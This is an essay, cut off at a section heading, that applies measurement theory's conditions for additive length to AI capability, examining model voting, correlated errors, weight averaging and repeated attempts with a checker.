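# Why AI capability has no operation like the joining of rods

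## What joining rods does for the measurement of length

Measurement theory studies how numbers represent properties such as length, weight and temperature, and which calculations with those numbers make sense. Length is its standard example because people can add lengths physically, by joining rods. Two equal rods laid end to end in a straight line make a rod twice as long as either. People now assign numbers to artificial intelligence (AI) systems too, and sometimes call one system twice as capable as another. To give that phrase the same sense as "twice as long", an operation on AI systems would have to do for capability what joining rods does for length.

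Suppose each rod is 10 inches long, so that the pair measures 20 inches. In centimetres, the lengths are 25.4 and 50.8. The ratio is 2 in both units, because converting inches to centimetres multiplies each length by 2.54 and the factor cancels. Suppes and Zinnes (1963), in *Basic Measurement Theory*, give the example that the ratio of the distance from Palo Alto to San Francisco to the distance from Washington to New York is the same in miles as in yards. "Twice as long" also has a meaning that doesn't depend on a ruler. One rod is twice as long as another if it matches two copies of the shorter rod laid end to end, which anyone with the rods can check.

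### What has to be true of the rods

The German scientist Hermann von Helmholtz (in 1887) and the mathematician Otto Hölder (in 1901) began the modern study of the facts that this kind of addition depends on. The psychologist R. Duncan Luce and the philosopher Patrick Suppes did much to build the later theory, and their *Representational Measurement Theory* lists conditions that together are enough for such addition.

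In the list, a ≿ b means that rod a reaches at least as far as rod b when the two are laid side by side and lined up at one end. Similarly, a ≻ b means that a reaches strictly farther, and a ~ b means that neither sticks out. The sign ∘ stands for a joining operation, which measurement theorists also call concatenation. It is a physical or procedural way of combining two objects into a third that can be compared with them. For rods, a ∘ b is a and b placed end to end in a straight line.

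| Condition | Statement | What would refute it with rods |
|---|---|---|
| Weak order | Any two rods compare; if a ≿ b and b ≿ c, then a ≿ c | a reaches at least as far as b, and b as far as c, yet c sticks out beyond a |
| Commutativity | a ∘ b ~ b ∘ a | Swapping the left rod and the right rod changes how far the pair reaches |
| Associativity | (a ∘ b) ∘ c ~ a ∘ (b ∘ c) | Joining the first two rods and then the third gives a different length from joining the last two first |
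| Monotonicity | a ≿ b exactly when a ∘ c ≿ b ∘ c | a is longer than b, but the difference vanishes or reverses once each has c on the end |
| Positivity | a ∘ a ≻ a | A rod joined to its equal reaches no farther than one of them alone |
| Archimedean | For any a and b, enough copies of a, joined, reach beyond b | Copies of a short rod never catch up with a long one, however many there are |
| Solvability | If a ≻ b, there is some c with a ≻ b ∘ c | Two rods differ in length and no rod is short enough to fit inside the gap |

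In *What Is Science?*, Norman Campbell, a physicist who became a philosopher of physics, treats the rules of measurement as laws that experiment has to establish, even though most of them look too obvious to need testing. He points out that they would be false of rods that were not straight and rigid. Commutativity fails, for example, with an elastic cord and a heavy bar. If the cord hangs from the ceiling and the bar hangs from the cord, the cord stretches. If the bar hangs from the ceiling and the cord hangs below it, the cord keeps nearly its natural length, so the total length is shorter.

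Even putting things in order by comparing them can fail. If each of a hundred rods is very slightly longer than the last, every rod looks equal to its neighbour, but the first and the hundredth plainly differ. This is why the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* warns that approximate equality is not transitive. Better instruments limit this problem to smaller differences, but for some attributes the problem lies in the comparison itself. Campbell's example is hardness, if "harder" is defined as "able to scratch". With some materials, the first scratches the second and the second scratches the third, but the first does not scratch the third, so no single ranking fits all the results.

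The last two rows of the table, the Archimedean condition and solvability, differ in kind from the rest. The Archimedean condition rules out a rod infinitely long compared with another. Luce and Suppes describe it as not directly testable; if a thousand copies of a short rod fall short of a long one, another thousand may be enough to match it. The condition becomes easy to refute when one knows how the operation works and can prove that further copies add nothing. Solvability requires the stock of rods to include very short ones. It is the most dispensable condition on the list, because Luce and another colleague showed in 1968 that a differently worded Archimedean condition makes it unnecessary.

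The theory also does not require that every pair of objects can be joined. The usual example is probability, where the chance that at least one of two events happens is the sum of their separate chances only if the events cannot happen together, so the operation exists for some pairs and not for others. Luce and Suppes note that the theory can be adapted to such partial operations.

### From rods to numbers

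If the conditions hold, it follows that one can assign a positive number f(a) to every rod a in such a way that

f(a) ≥ f(b) exactly when a ≿ b, and

f(a ∘ b) = f(a) + f(b).

Measurement theorists call such an assignment a representation, and they call an attribute *extensive* if its joining operation behaves in this way, like the addition of positive numbers. The first line could hold for any ranking, but the second comes from the joining operation. It makes the strong claim that the number for two physically joined objects always equals the sum of their separate numbers.

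Luce and Suppes (1974), in *Theory of Measurement*, describe how counting assigns numbers to lengths, using a foot rule u and a house stud a (an upright timber in a wall). We lay copies of the rule end to end beside the stud and count how many fit. If seven fit and an eighth sticks out, the stud is at least 7 feet long and less than 8. For a more precise figure, we lay ten studs of the same length end to end and count again. If 76 rules fit, each stud is at least 7.6 feet long and less than 7.7. If 765 rules fit along a hundred studs, each is at least 7.65 feet long and less than 7.66. In general, if m rules fit along n studs, m/n is within 1/n of the stud's length in feet, f(a), and approaches it as n grows.

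A series of lengths made of one unit, two equal units joined, three joined, and so on is called a *standard sequence*. A ruler is a standard sequence marked in advance on a strip of wood. If one rod reaches the sixth mark and another reaches the eighteenth, the second is three times as long, because it matches eighteen units and the first matches six. On a ruler with a different unit, the counts might be 15 and 45, but the ratio would still be three.

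Rods seldom end exactly on a ruler's mark. Suppes (2009), in *Measurement Theory and Engineering*, treats the result of a measurement as the two neighbouring marks that the object's length falls between, and shows that such results can still be added. If one rod is between 7 and 8 centimetres long and another is between 4 and 5, the two joined must be either between 11 and 12 or between 12 and 13, and measuring the joined pair shows which. Real rods therefore need to satisfy the conditions only to within the precision of the instruments.

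How much choice is left in the numbers? Very little, and the stud shows why. Let f be any assignment that respects both the order and the joining. Since n studs reach at least as far as m rules and fall short of m + 1,

m · f(u) ≤ n · f(a) < (m + 1) · f(u),

and dividing through by n · f(u) gives

m/n ≤ f(a)/f(u) < (m + 1)/n.

The two outer terms contain only counts of rules and studs, and they converge as n grows, so every acceptable assignment gives the same ratio of stud to rule. The only choice left is the number for the rule itself, which may be 1 (foot), 12 (inches) or 30.48 (centimetres). Suppes states this result as a theorem: a second assignment f′ is acceptable if and only if f′ = αf for some positive number α. He adds that a chemist who reports that a sample weighs 1.679 grams has established only the ratio between the sample and the gram weight in the set.

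The quotient of two length measurements means "so many times as long" because people have agreed to let addition stand for joining. They could let multiplication stand for it instead, writing 2 for a single unit rod, 4 for two joined, 8 for three and 16 for four. These numbers would still represent the order of the rods and the joining correctly, and Suppes observes that mathematics gives no reason to prefer one system to the other. But dividing the four-unit rod's number, 16, by the two-unit rod's number, 4, would give 4, even though the first rod is only twice as long as the second. The physical fact that the four-unit rod matches two copies of the two-unit rod does not depend on any convention.

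### Operations that combine things without adding them

Many ways of combining two things produce a third that can be compared with them, but do not work like joining rods. If a litre of water at 20 °C is mixed with a litre at 60 °C and little heat escapes, the mixture settles at about 40 °C. Mixing passes some of the tests, since the order of pouring does not matter and the warmer of two jugs still gives the warmer mixture when each is mixed with the same third jug. But it fails positivity, because water at 20 °C mixed with water at 20 °C stays at 20 °C. An operation that returns the same amount when a thing is joined to its equal is *idempotent*. An idempotent operation cannot build a standard sequence, because adding more litres at 20 °C leaves the temperature unchanged, and no number of them will match a litre at 60 °C.

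Associativity fails as well, if one mixes equal volumes at every step. Mix 20 °C with 20 °C, then take a litre of the result and mix it with a litre at 80 °C, and the outcome is 50 °C. Start instead by mixing 20 °C with 80 °C, which gives 50 °C, and mix a litre of that with 20 °C: the outcome is 35 °C. Luce and Suppes treat such cases under the heading of averaging, with the general form

f(x ∘ y) = w · f(x) + (1 − w) · f(y),

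where w is a fixed weight, one half for equal volumes. Putting y = x gives f(x) back at once.

An averaging operation supports a numerical scale but cannot fix its zero. If we add the same constant β to every value in f(a ∘ b) = wf(a) + (1 − w)f(b), the equation remains true, because the weights w and 1 − w sum to 1 and both sides increase by β. For joining rods, where f(a ∘ b) = f(a) + f(b), the same change adds β to the left side and 2β to the right, so the equation holds only if β is 0. Joining rods therefore fixes the zero of length, which is why ratios of lengths are meaningful.

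Taking the larger of two values is another way of combining them that does not add. Two rods tied side by side, level at one end, reach only as far as the longer rod. This operation is commutative and associative, but it lacks the other properties that matter for counting. Bundling a rod with another of equal length adds no length. If a 30-centimetre rod and a 20-centimetre rod are each tied to a 50-centimetre rod, both bundles reach 50 centimetres, so the difference between the first two rods disappears and monotonicity fails. A bundle of ten thousand 10-centimetre rods is still shorter than a single 11-centimetre rod. The same rods add when joined end to end, so "length is extensive" is a statement about length together with one particular way of joining.

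One act of joining can also add up one attribute and leave another unchanged. Campbell illustrates this with two identical sacks of potatoes emptied into a single sack. The new sack differs from the old ones in weight and cost, but not in variety or in how well the potatoes cook. Mixing water with water likewise adds the volumes but averages the temperatures. Anyone who proposes a joining operation therefore has to say which attribute it is supposed to add.

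Joining need not mean putting pieces next to each other in space. Two 100-ohm resistors connected in series, so that the current passes through one and then the other, have a combined resistance of 200 ohms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Campbell for this case and adds that objects of equal resistance are generally not equal in size, so the sum does not follow the spatial parts as a sum of lengths does. The series connection qualifies because it obeys the same rules as addition. Connecting the same resistors in parallel gives 50 ohms, less than either alone, so it fails positivity for resistance, although it does add conductance, the reciprocal of resistance. An operation on AI systems would not have to resemble laying rods in a line, but it would have to follow the rules.

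### Ratio scales, interval scales and derived quantities

Length is on a *ratio scale*, where only the unit is arbitrary and the only permitted change is multiplication by a positive constant, x → αx. Temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit is on an *interval scale*, where the zero is also arbitrary and the permitted change is x → αx + β. For example, a temperature in Fahrenheit is 9/5 times the temperature in Celsius, plus 32.

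Which statements about measurements are meaningful depends on the type of scale. Under Suppes's general test, a statement about measured quantities has empirical meaning only if it stays true, or stays false, under every permitted change of scale. "Twice as long" passes this test. "Twice as hot" fails it when said of Celsius readings, because 60 °C and 30 °C become 140 °F and 86 °F, a ratio of only about 1.63. Ratios of temperature differences do stay the same. The step from 30 °C to 60 °C is twice the step from 15 °C to 30 °C, and in Fahrenheit the steps are 54 and 27 degrees, also two to one. The Kelvin scale, whose zero is not arbitrary, does allow ratios of temperature, so a joining operation may not be the only way to get a ratio scale.

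Campbell called measurement of the kind that works for rods *fundamental*, because it does not rest on the measurement of anything else. A body has weight 2, he explains, if two bodies of weight 1 combined would balance it. Densities do not add in this way. Mercury is about 13½ times as dense as water, but combining 13½ pieces of water produces something only as dense as water. People can still rank liquids by density, by finding a body that floats in one and sinks in the other. They get numbers by dividing weight by volume, which gives 10 pounds per gallon for water and 135 for mercury. Campbell called this *derived* measurement. It works only because of a further experimental law, that for any one substance weight is proportional to volume. Without that law, a large piece of iron and a small one could have different densities.

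According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a derived magnitude can become a fundamental one when somebody discovers a suitable operation for it. Campbell held that psychology had no such operations and therefore no measurement, which psychologists disputed. Luce and Suppes, in their 1974 article, agree with him at least about the operations. They list intelligence, loudness, utility and hunger among the attributes for which nobody had found a suitable way of joining.

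### What there is to join in AI

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers set by training on data. A language model, for instance, takes in text and produces text. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results, and the score is often the share of tasks the model gets right. A capability is something a model can do, such as finding a bug in software or proving a theorem. People who call one model more capable than another usually mean that it can do harder tasks, or that it succeeds more often at tasks of the same difficulty.

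A benchmark score is evidence about capability much as an exam mark is evidence about a student. Luce and Suppes remark that ability tests for people count correct answers, but that no axioms about ability underlie the count. A model with 80 right answers has twice as many as a model with 40, which is a true ratio of answers. Replacing some of the easy questions with hard ones would probably change that ratio, even though neither model had changed.

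Capability is also hard to order. Campbell observes that one can rank shades of red from light to dark, or rank hues by their redness, but that colours as a whole do not fall into a single line. The same may be true of models, if one model is better at mathematics and another at translation. Models can still be ordered by a single attribute, such as the chance of success on a stated set of tasks, as long as one keeps to it. It then makes sense to ask about joining them.

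The objects come in different kinds, and an argument about AI can switch between them without anyone noticing. *Systems* are the closest counterpart of rods. Examples include two models that vote on an answer, one model that makes several attempts, and a team of copies that divide up a job. *Resources* are what goes into a system, above all compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run a model. *Tasks* are what the system has to do, and people can chain short ones into a long one. Resources and tasks can both be joined, but joining them adds up compute or working time rather than capability. A billion arithmetic operations followed by another billion make two billion, and an hour's work followed by another hour's work makes two hours.

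Psychologists met the same problem with sound. Combining two physical sound intensities is easy, but as Luce and Suppes point out, it only recovers the physical measure, which corresponds badly to people's judgments of when a tone is half as loud. Similarly, doubling the compute behind a model does not establish that its capability has doubled.

A candidate for the joining of AI systems, resources or tasks has to face these questions:

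- Is there one attribute on which all the objects compare, with comparisons that never run in a circle?
- Does joining two of the objects give a third that the same comparison applies to?
- Is the result the same when the two change places, and when three of them are grouped differently?
- If a is ahead of b, does a joined to c stay ahead of b joined to c, whatever c is?
- Does a thing joined to its equal exceed either of them alone, or is the operation idempotent?
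- Do enough copies of a weaker thing, joined, match any stronger thing?
- Is there always something small enough to fit into the gap between two unequal things?
- Is the attribute that adds capability itself, or a quantity that goes with it, such as compute, time, cost or the number of answers?

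## Voting among models and averaging their weights

A common way to combine AI models is to have them all answer the same question and take the most common answer as the group's. The group can then take the same test as its members and be compared with them on accuracy, the chance of correctly answering a question from a stated set. Voting passes the test of order because accuracies are single numbers, which can always be ranked, and it passes the test of commutativity because swapping two voters doesn't change the result. It fails the test of positivity because two equally accurate models voting together are no more accurate than either one alone.

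### Two voters

Take questions with two possible answers, one of them right. One model is right with probability p₁, another with probability p₂, and a fair coin breaks ties. The pair is right whenever both models are right, and half the time when only one is. If the models err independently, the pair's accuracy is

p₁p₂ + ½[p₁(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)p₂] = (p₁ + p₂)/2,

because the products cancel. The result does not even need independence. On any single question the pair's chance of success is 1, ½ or 0, depending on whether two, one or neither of the models is right. That is the average of the two models' own results on the question, so the averages agree over any set of questions too.

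A vote between two models works like mixing equal volumes of water, which averages their temperatures. Combining a model that scores 0.8 with one that scores 0.6 gives 0.7, and combining two models that score 0.8 gives 0.8. Because combining equals leaves the score unchanged, the operation is idempotent and cannot produce a standard sequence, in which each added copy of a unit increases the total.

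*Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (Liu, 2026) studies repeated calls to one model, where a call is a single request for an answer. If the calls on a question are independent and a coin flip breaks ties, an even number of votes is exactly as accurate as the odd number just below it. Four votes are as accurate as three, for example, and six as accurate as five. The last vote can change the result only by turning a one-vote lead into a tie, and it does this to correct majorities exactly as often as to wrong ones.

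### Three voters and more

Someone who wants to add models by voting might therefore join three at a time. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the classic result on majority voting in 1785. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) sets out its assumptions: the voters are equally competent, each is more likely to be right than wrong, they vote independently, and each chooses one of two options. For odd numbers of voters, the chance of a correct majority then rises toward certainty as the group grows.

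Three independent voters with accuracy p produce a correct majority with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p). At p = 0.6 this is 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648. Nine such voters reach 0.733, and 101 reach about 0.98. But at p = 0.4 the formula gives 0.064 + 0.288 = 0.352, so three voters do worse together than one does alone. Adding more lowers the figure further, so no number of voters at 0.4 can match a single voter at 0.41. This breaks the Archimedean condition, as would rods that got shorter when joined.

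Voting is not associative even if every voter's accuracy is above one half. Nine voters with accuracy 0.6 reach 0.733 in a single majority vote, but only 0.716 if they first vote in three groups of three and the three group answers then go to a second vote. Suppose five of the nine are right. They win a single vote, but in 27 of the 126 ways of distributing five correct votes, one group holds three of them and the other groups hold one each, so the correct side loses two groups to one. Grouping also produces the right answer in 27 cases with only four correct votes, which would lose a single vote. But each pattern with five correct votes is 1.5 times as likely as each pattern with four, so grouping lowers accuracy overall. Using some other function of accuracy would not help, because an additive scale would have to give both arrangements nine times the value of one voter, and equal values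 would mean equal accuracy, which the two arrangements do not have.

Adding voters can also lower accuracy when the new voters are weaker. If two independent voters with accuracy 0.6 join a stronger one, the accuracy of the majority vote falls from the stronger voter's 0.9 to 0.792. The two weaker voters correct the stronger one 3.6% of the time, when it is wrong and they are both right, but they overrule it 14.4% of the time, when it is right and they are both wrong.

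The obvious remedy is to give better voters more weight. For independent voters on two-option questions, the best weight is the logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the voter's accuracy. This is 2.20 for the strong voter and 0.41 for each weak one. The two weak voters together have a weight of 0.81, too little to outweigh the strong one, so the group's accuracy stays at 0.9. The three voters behave like rods tied side by side, whose total length is that of the longest rod. Six voters at 0.6 could outweigh the strong voter, but only when all six agreed.

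One quantity that does add in voting is the logarithm of the odds that the leading answer is right. If both answers were equally likely at the outset, independent voters are each right with probability p, and one answer leads by d votes, then the odds that it is right are (p/(1 − p)) to the power d. This follows from a formula in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026). Each extra vote of lead therefore adds the same amount to the logarithm. For fourteen voters at p = 0.7, the overall chance of a correct result is 0.938, but after an 8–6 split it is only 0.845. However, the logarithm measures the evidence for one answer to one question, with votes for opposite answers cancelling, rather than an amount of capability that a model carries from question to question.

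People who discuss how sure they are do more than count votes. *Haptic communication optimises joint decisions and affords implicit confidence sharing* uses a model in which two observers with sensitivities s₁ and s₂ (roughly, how sharply each can tell two stimuli apart) reach a joint sensitivity of (s₁ + s₂)/√2. Two equally sensitive observers do gain in this model, by a factor of about 1.41, so positivity holds in that case. But if one observer's sensitivity is less than about 0.41 of the other's, the pair does worse than its better member. The order of grouping also matters. With sensitivities of 1, 1 and 2, joining the equal pair first gives 2.41, while joining a 1 with the 2 first gives 2.21. So an operation can produce a gain for equal observers and still not be additive.

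### Why shared errors set a ceiling

In Condorcet's jury theorem, a majority vote becomes almost certain to be right as voters are added because the voters' errors are independent, whereas models' errors are not. In the extreme case, where a model always gives the same answer to the same question, a vote among a million copies is only as accurate as one copy.

A milder case shows why adding voters can raise accuracy only up to a limit. Suppose every model is right with probability 0.7 on four fifths of the questions, and with probability 0.2 on the rest, which contain some trap. Average accuracy is 0.6, as before, and by coincidence a vote of three again reaches 0.648. As more models vote, the majority will almost certainly be right on the ordinary questions and wrong on the trap questions, so its accuracy approaches 0.8 but never exceeds it. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that, in general, with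 unlimited voters, the chance of a wrong majority equals the chance of drawing a question on which each voter is more likely to be wrong than right.

The same paper gives a rule of thumb for the size of the loss. If the correctness of any two voters has correlation γ, then n voters are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)γ)

independent ones, which can never exceed 1/γ. At a correlation of only 0.1, a thousand voters are worth about ten. An approximation in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) converts this number into accuracy. For a thousand voters at 0.6 with that correlation, it gives about 0.74, whereas a thousand independent voters would almost never be wrong.

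Would a cleverer rule than majority voting escape the ceiling? Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, prove that under one natural model of shared errors it would not. They give each model a hidden score on each question,

Z = √ρ · U + √(1 − ρ) · ξ,

where U is a normally distributed quantity common to all the models, ξ is a separate one for each model, and ρ is the correlation between any two models' scores. A model errs when its score falls below a threshold, which they set so that every model has the same accuracy α, above one half. With a very large number of models the separate parts average out, but U does not. Most of the models are wrong whenever U falls below Φ⁻¹(1 − α)/√ρ, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The error of the best possible rule therefore tends to

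Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α)/√ρ),

which is above zero whenever ρ is. Among 12 models answering medical questions, Turkmen and colleagues found an average ρ of 0.55. With that correlation and an accuracy of 80%, endless additional models would reduce the error from 20% to about 13% and no further. On film reviews they found an average of 0.90, for which the same calculation gives a floor of about 19%. Real models do not all have the same accuracy and correlation, so these figures are illustrations. But simulated errors from a version of the model with separate correlations for each pair closely matched how often the 12 models failed together.

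### How far real models err together

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the wrong answers of many models on multiple-choice questions. In one collection, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. In another, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figure was 42%, compared with 12.7% for random choice. Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after the researchers controlled for company and design. If that pattern persists, models will become less independent voters as they become more accurate.

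In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge, for 1,000 pairs of sentences, whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as right if it matched the majority of 100 human annotators. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, and a larger panel with the same correlation could not exceed about 2.6. The vote was right on 72.0% of the items, compared with about 94% in a simulation of nine independent models with the same individual error patterns.

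Some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since Kohli deliberately included many items on which the annotators disagreed. But item difficulty explained only 6.8% of the gap. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Standard methods of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap, even with access to the correct answers.

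In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (5 October 2026), Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues found a similar result in law. They gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions, each with four options and one right answer. Law students and the project's legal team wrote the questions, and legal experts reviewed them. The models had no internet access. Their accuracy ranged from 0.577 to 0.905 and averaged about 0.75. The majority vote scored 0.843, above the average but below each of the four best models. Models that missed the same question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

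| Questions | Models voting | Accuracy of the vote | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colombian law (Manrique and colleagues) | 15 | 84.3% | 90.5% |
| Sentence pairs, first set (Kohli) | 9 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Sentence pairs, second set (Kohli) | 9 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation (Kohli) | 9 | 88.7% | 91.2% |

The shortfall in law must come largely from errors the models share, because fifteen independent voters with the same unequal accuracies would produce a correct majority on about 98% of questions.

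Manrique and colleagues also report that at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, and conclude that the group collectively "knows" the answer. This is weak evidence, because 15 people guessing at random among four options would include at least one correct guess on 98.7% of questions. A correct answer among the 15 is useful only if something, such as a checker, can pick it out, and a vote cannot do this when most of the models are wrong.

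### More votes from one model

Voting can also use a single model. Many language models choose their words partly at random, so one model may give different answers when asked the same question repeatedly. In a method called self-consistency, engineers take the most common answer.

Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024) reported early evidence in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?* that adding votes can lower accuracy. They tested GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that later systems have long surpassed, on 500 claims for fact-checking. As the number of calls increased from 2 to 1,000, accuracy first rose and then fell, which they attributed to the mix of easy and hard questions. On one claim the model gave the right answer 67% of the time, so more calls made the vote more likely to be right. On another it gave the right answer 34% of the time and one particular wrong answer 56% of the time, so more calls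 made that wrong answer more likely to win.

An example with two-option questions shows why accuracy can rise and then fall as calls are added. Suppose a model is right with probability 0.85 on half the questions and 0.4 on the other half. Accuracy rises from 0.625 with one call to 0.646 with three, because the gain on the easy questions outweighs the loss on the hard ones. After that, there is little left to gain on the easy questions, and the losses on the hard ones lower accuracy to 0.645 with five calls and 0.639 with seven. Accuracy approaches 0.5 as the number of calls grows without limit. Adding equal calls can therefore reduce accuracy, whereas adding rods to a row never makes it shorter.

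Liu's paper, first released in May 2026, shows that a model's accuracy on one call does not determine what it gains from voting. If a model is right with probability q on a question, a majority vote of three calls changes that probability by q(1 − q)(2q − 1). The change is zero when q is 0 or 1, so a model that is always right on 80% of questions and always wrong on the rest stays at 80% after any number of votes. A model with an 80% chance on every question rises to 89.6% with three votes. Making two calls per question can help distinguish these cases by measuring how often the model's answers disagree. A vote of three can change accuracy by at most half that rate.

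Liu tested three small models on two yes-or-no tasks, deciding whether a sentence answers a question and spotting duplicate questions. Each model ran at several settings of temperature, which controls how random its output is. When Llama 3.1-8B's temperature was raised from 0.2 to 2.0 on the duplicate-question task, its single answers became less accurate, but the gain from five votes rose from −0.06 to +2.57 percentage points. Qwen2.5-7B gave the most accurate single answers but gained at most 0.17 points from five votes on either task.

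One pair of results switched order with voting. On the sentence task, Phi-4-mini at a high temperature was 0.86 points behind Llama at a low temperature with one call each, but 1.04 points ahead with five votes each. The margins are small, but an extensive attribute cannot reverse in this way, because if one rod is longer than another, five copies of it laid end to end are longer than five copies of the other.

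### The benefits of a diverse group

Voting can still help. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, report that self-consistency raised the average score of small models on four tests of mathematics and general knowledge from 48.6% to 53.2%. Votes can also help when the same model is given different inputs about a problem. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) describes three classifiers that sort speakers in recordings of city council meetings. All three use one underlying model, but their different inputs lead to different mistakes, and their vote reaches 87.7%, more than any of them alone. Someone who has no answer key and cannot tell which of 15 models is best may also reasonably prefer a vote to picking one model at random.

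Turkmen and colleagues looked for groups of models that benefit from such differences. They used medical questions converted to yes-or-no form and combined the models' answers with a rule fitted to past data rather than by simple majority. The five most accurate models had a joint error of 17.0%, while five chosen for what each added to the others had an error of 16.3%. Replacing some of the stronger models with weaker ones thus improved the group modestly, whereas replacing one of several joined rods with a shorter one always reduces the total length.

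Diversity helps because the result of a vote depends on which questions each model gets wrong, and this dependence is also why voting is not addition. Suppose three models each answer two of three questions correctly. If each misses a different question, two of them are right every time, and the vote gets all three questions right. If they all miss the same question, the vote gets two. The models' individual accuracies are the same in both cases, so the result can't be calculated from them alone. An additive scale needs a number for each model that stays the same whichever models it is combined with, but a model's contribution to a vote depends on the other members, and an exact copy of one of them may contribute nothing.

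### Averaging weights

One can also combine the models themselves, rather than their answers, by averaging their weights (the numbers set during training). If two models have the same design, their weights match up one to one, and averaging each pair produces a third model that can be tested in the same way.

Averaging a model with itself returns the same model, because (w + w)/2 = w for any list of weights w. Positivity therefore fails for every model and every test, without any assumption about questions or errors. Grouping also matters, as it does when mixing water. Averaging A with B and then the result with C can give a different model from averaging A with the average of B and C.

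Averaging weights also has a problem that mixing water does not, because two models can behave identically and still have different weights. For example, a tiny network with two internal units can output its input x unchanged. The first unit gives x if x is positive and 0 otherwise, the second does the same with −x, and the network subtracts the second result from the first. A twin network with the two units swapped also outputs x. But when the two networks are averaged, each weight of 1 is paired with a weight of −1, so all the weights become zero and the output is always 0. Averaging the first network with itself would have left it unchanged, so the result depends on how the weights are arranged and not only on how capable the two models are.

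## Repeated attempts with a checker

A majority vote rejects a correct answer whenever most of the votes are wrong. Some tasks allow a better rule because a machine can test each answer separately. A proof checker accepts a mathematical proof only if every step is valid. Programmers write unit tests, short programs that run a piece of code on sample inputs and compare the results with the correct ones. With a checker, a system can keep trying until an attempt passes, so it needs only one correct attempt, even among hundreds of failures.

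Here, joining system a to system b means pooling their attempts. Both systems attempt the task, and the pair succeeds if at least one attempt is correct. Researchers call the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds *pass@k*. A system's *coverage* is the share of a set of problems that it solves in this way. On a single task, pooling does add something, in the same sense that joining rods adds length.

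### Addition on a single task

Suppose the attempts are independent and the checker never makes a mistake. The pair fails only if both systems fail, so

1 − p(a ∘ b) = (1 − p(a)) · (1 − p(b)),

where p is the chance of success. Failure chances multiply, just as success chances do in a job where every step has to go right. Logarithms turn the product into a sum. If h(a) = −ln(1 − p(a)), then

h(a ∘ b) = h(a) + h(b),

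which is the equation for the lengths of joined rods. The quantity h is the *negative log failure rate*. For a system that succeeds 20% of the time, it grows as follows.

| Attempts | Chance that all fail | Chance of success | Negative log failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.223 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.446 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.893 |
| 8 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 1.785 |

The last column doubles from one row to the next, although the chance of success does not. These rows belong to a standard sequence, which gives "twice" a physical meaning. A second system that succeeds 36% of the time measures twice as much as the first on this task, because one of its attempts has the same chance of success as two of the first system's. Only the unit is arbitrary. With logarithms to base 2, a system with a 50% chance of success would measure 1 instead of 0.693, and every ratio would stay the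 same.

The other conditions hold too, provided that every system has some chance of success and some chance of failure. Any two systems can be compared, because their chances of success on the task are numbers. The order and grouping of the attempts don't affect the product of the failure chances. If a is ahead of b, pooling each with c keeps a ahead, because both failure chances shrink by the same factor. Positivity holds because two attempts have a better chance of success than one. Enough attempts by a weak system overtake a single attempt by any stronger one. For example, a system with a 1% chance per attempt needs 459 attempts to pass a single attempt with a 99% chance. Solvability requires very weak systems, which can be made by running any system only when a random number generator permits it. If that happens one time in a thousand, the system's chance of success falls to a thousandth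 of what it was.

A system that always succeeds would have an infinite value, and one that never succeeds would have a value of zero, so neither can be treated like a rod. Independence between attempts also matters, because a second attempt doesn't help if the model always gives the same answer.

In *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws*, Levi (2024) considers attempts that repeat one another to some degree. In one version of the model, the i-th attempt counts as i^(−κ) of an independent one, where κ measures the repetition. If κ is 0, every attempt counts in full. If κ is 1, the second attempt counts as a half and the third as a third, so a hundred attempts count as about 5.2 independent ones. If κ is 2, no number of attempts counts as more than 1.65 independent ones, so the Archimedean condition fails even on a single task.

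### A ratio that changes with the task

Suppose a strong model solves a task 75% of the time and a weak one solves it 50% of the time. Their negative log failure rates are 1.386 and 0.693, a ratio of 2 to 1, so two attempts by the weak model match one by the strong model. If the same two models try a harder task, the strong one might succeed 50% of the time and the weak one 1% of the time. The values are then 0.693 and 0.01005, a ratio of about 69 to 1, so the weak model needs 69 attempts to match one attempt by the strong model.

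If one rod is twice as long as another, it is twice as long wherever they are measured. The negative log failure rate, by contrast, gives each task its own ratio scale, and the ratio between two models differs from task to task. Even their order may change, if the weaker model is better at some third task.

Adding up each model's values over a set of tasks does not repair this, because the ratio between the models' totals depends on the choice of tasks. The total is still additive, since each value is. For the two tasks above, the strong model's total is 2.079 and the weak model's is 0.703, a ratio of about 3 to 1. More tasks of the first kind would bring the ratio closer to 2, and more of the second kind would raise it.

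The total is also an odd measure. If a model's results on different tasks are independent, the total is the negative logarithm of the chance that the model fails *every* task in the set. Suppose one model solves the first of two tasks 99.9% of the time and never solves the second, while another solves each of them 90% of the time. The first model has the higher total, 6.9 against 4.6, although it solves only about one task on average and the other solves 1.8. People who rank models by how many tasks they solve would reverse that order, and the addition no longer works for their ranking.

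### Why coverage grows slowly over many tasks

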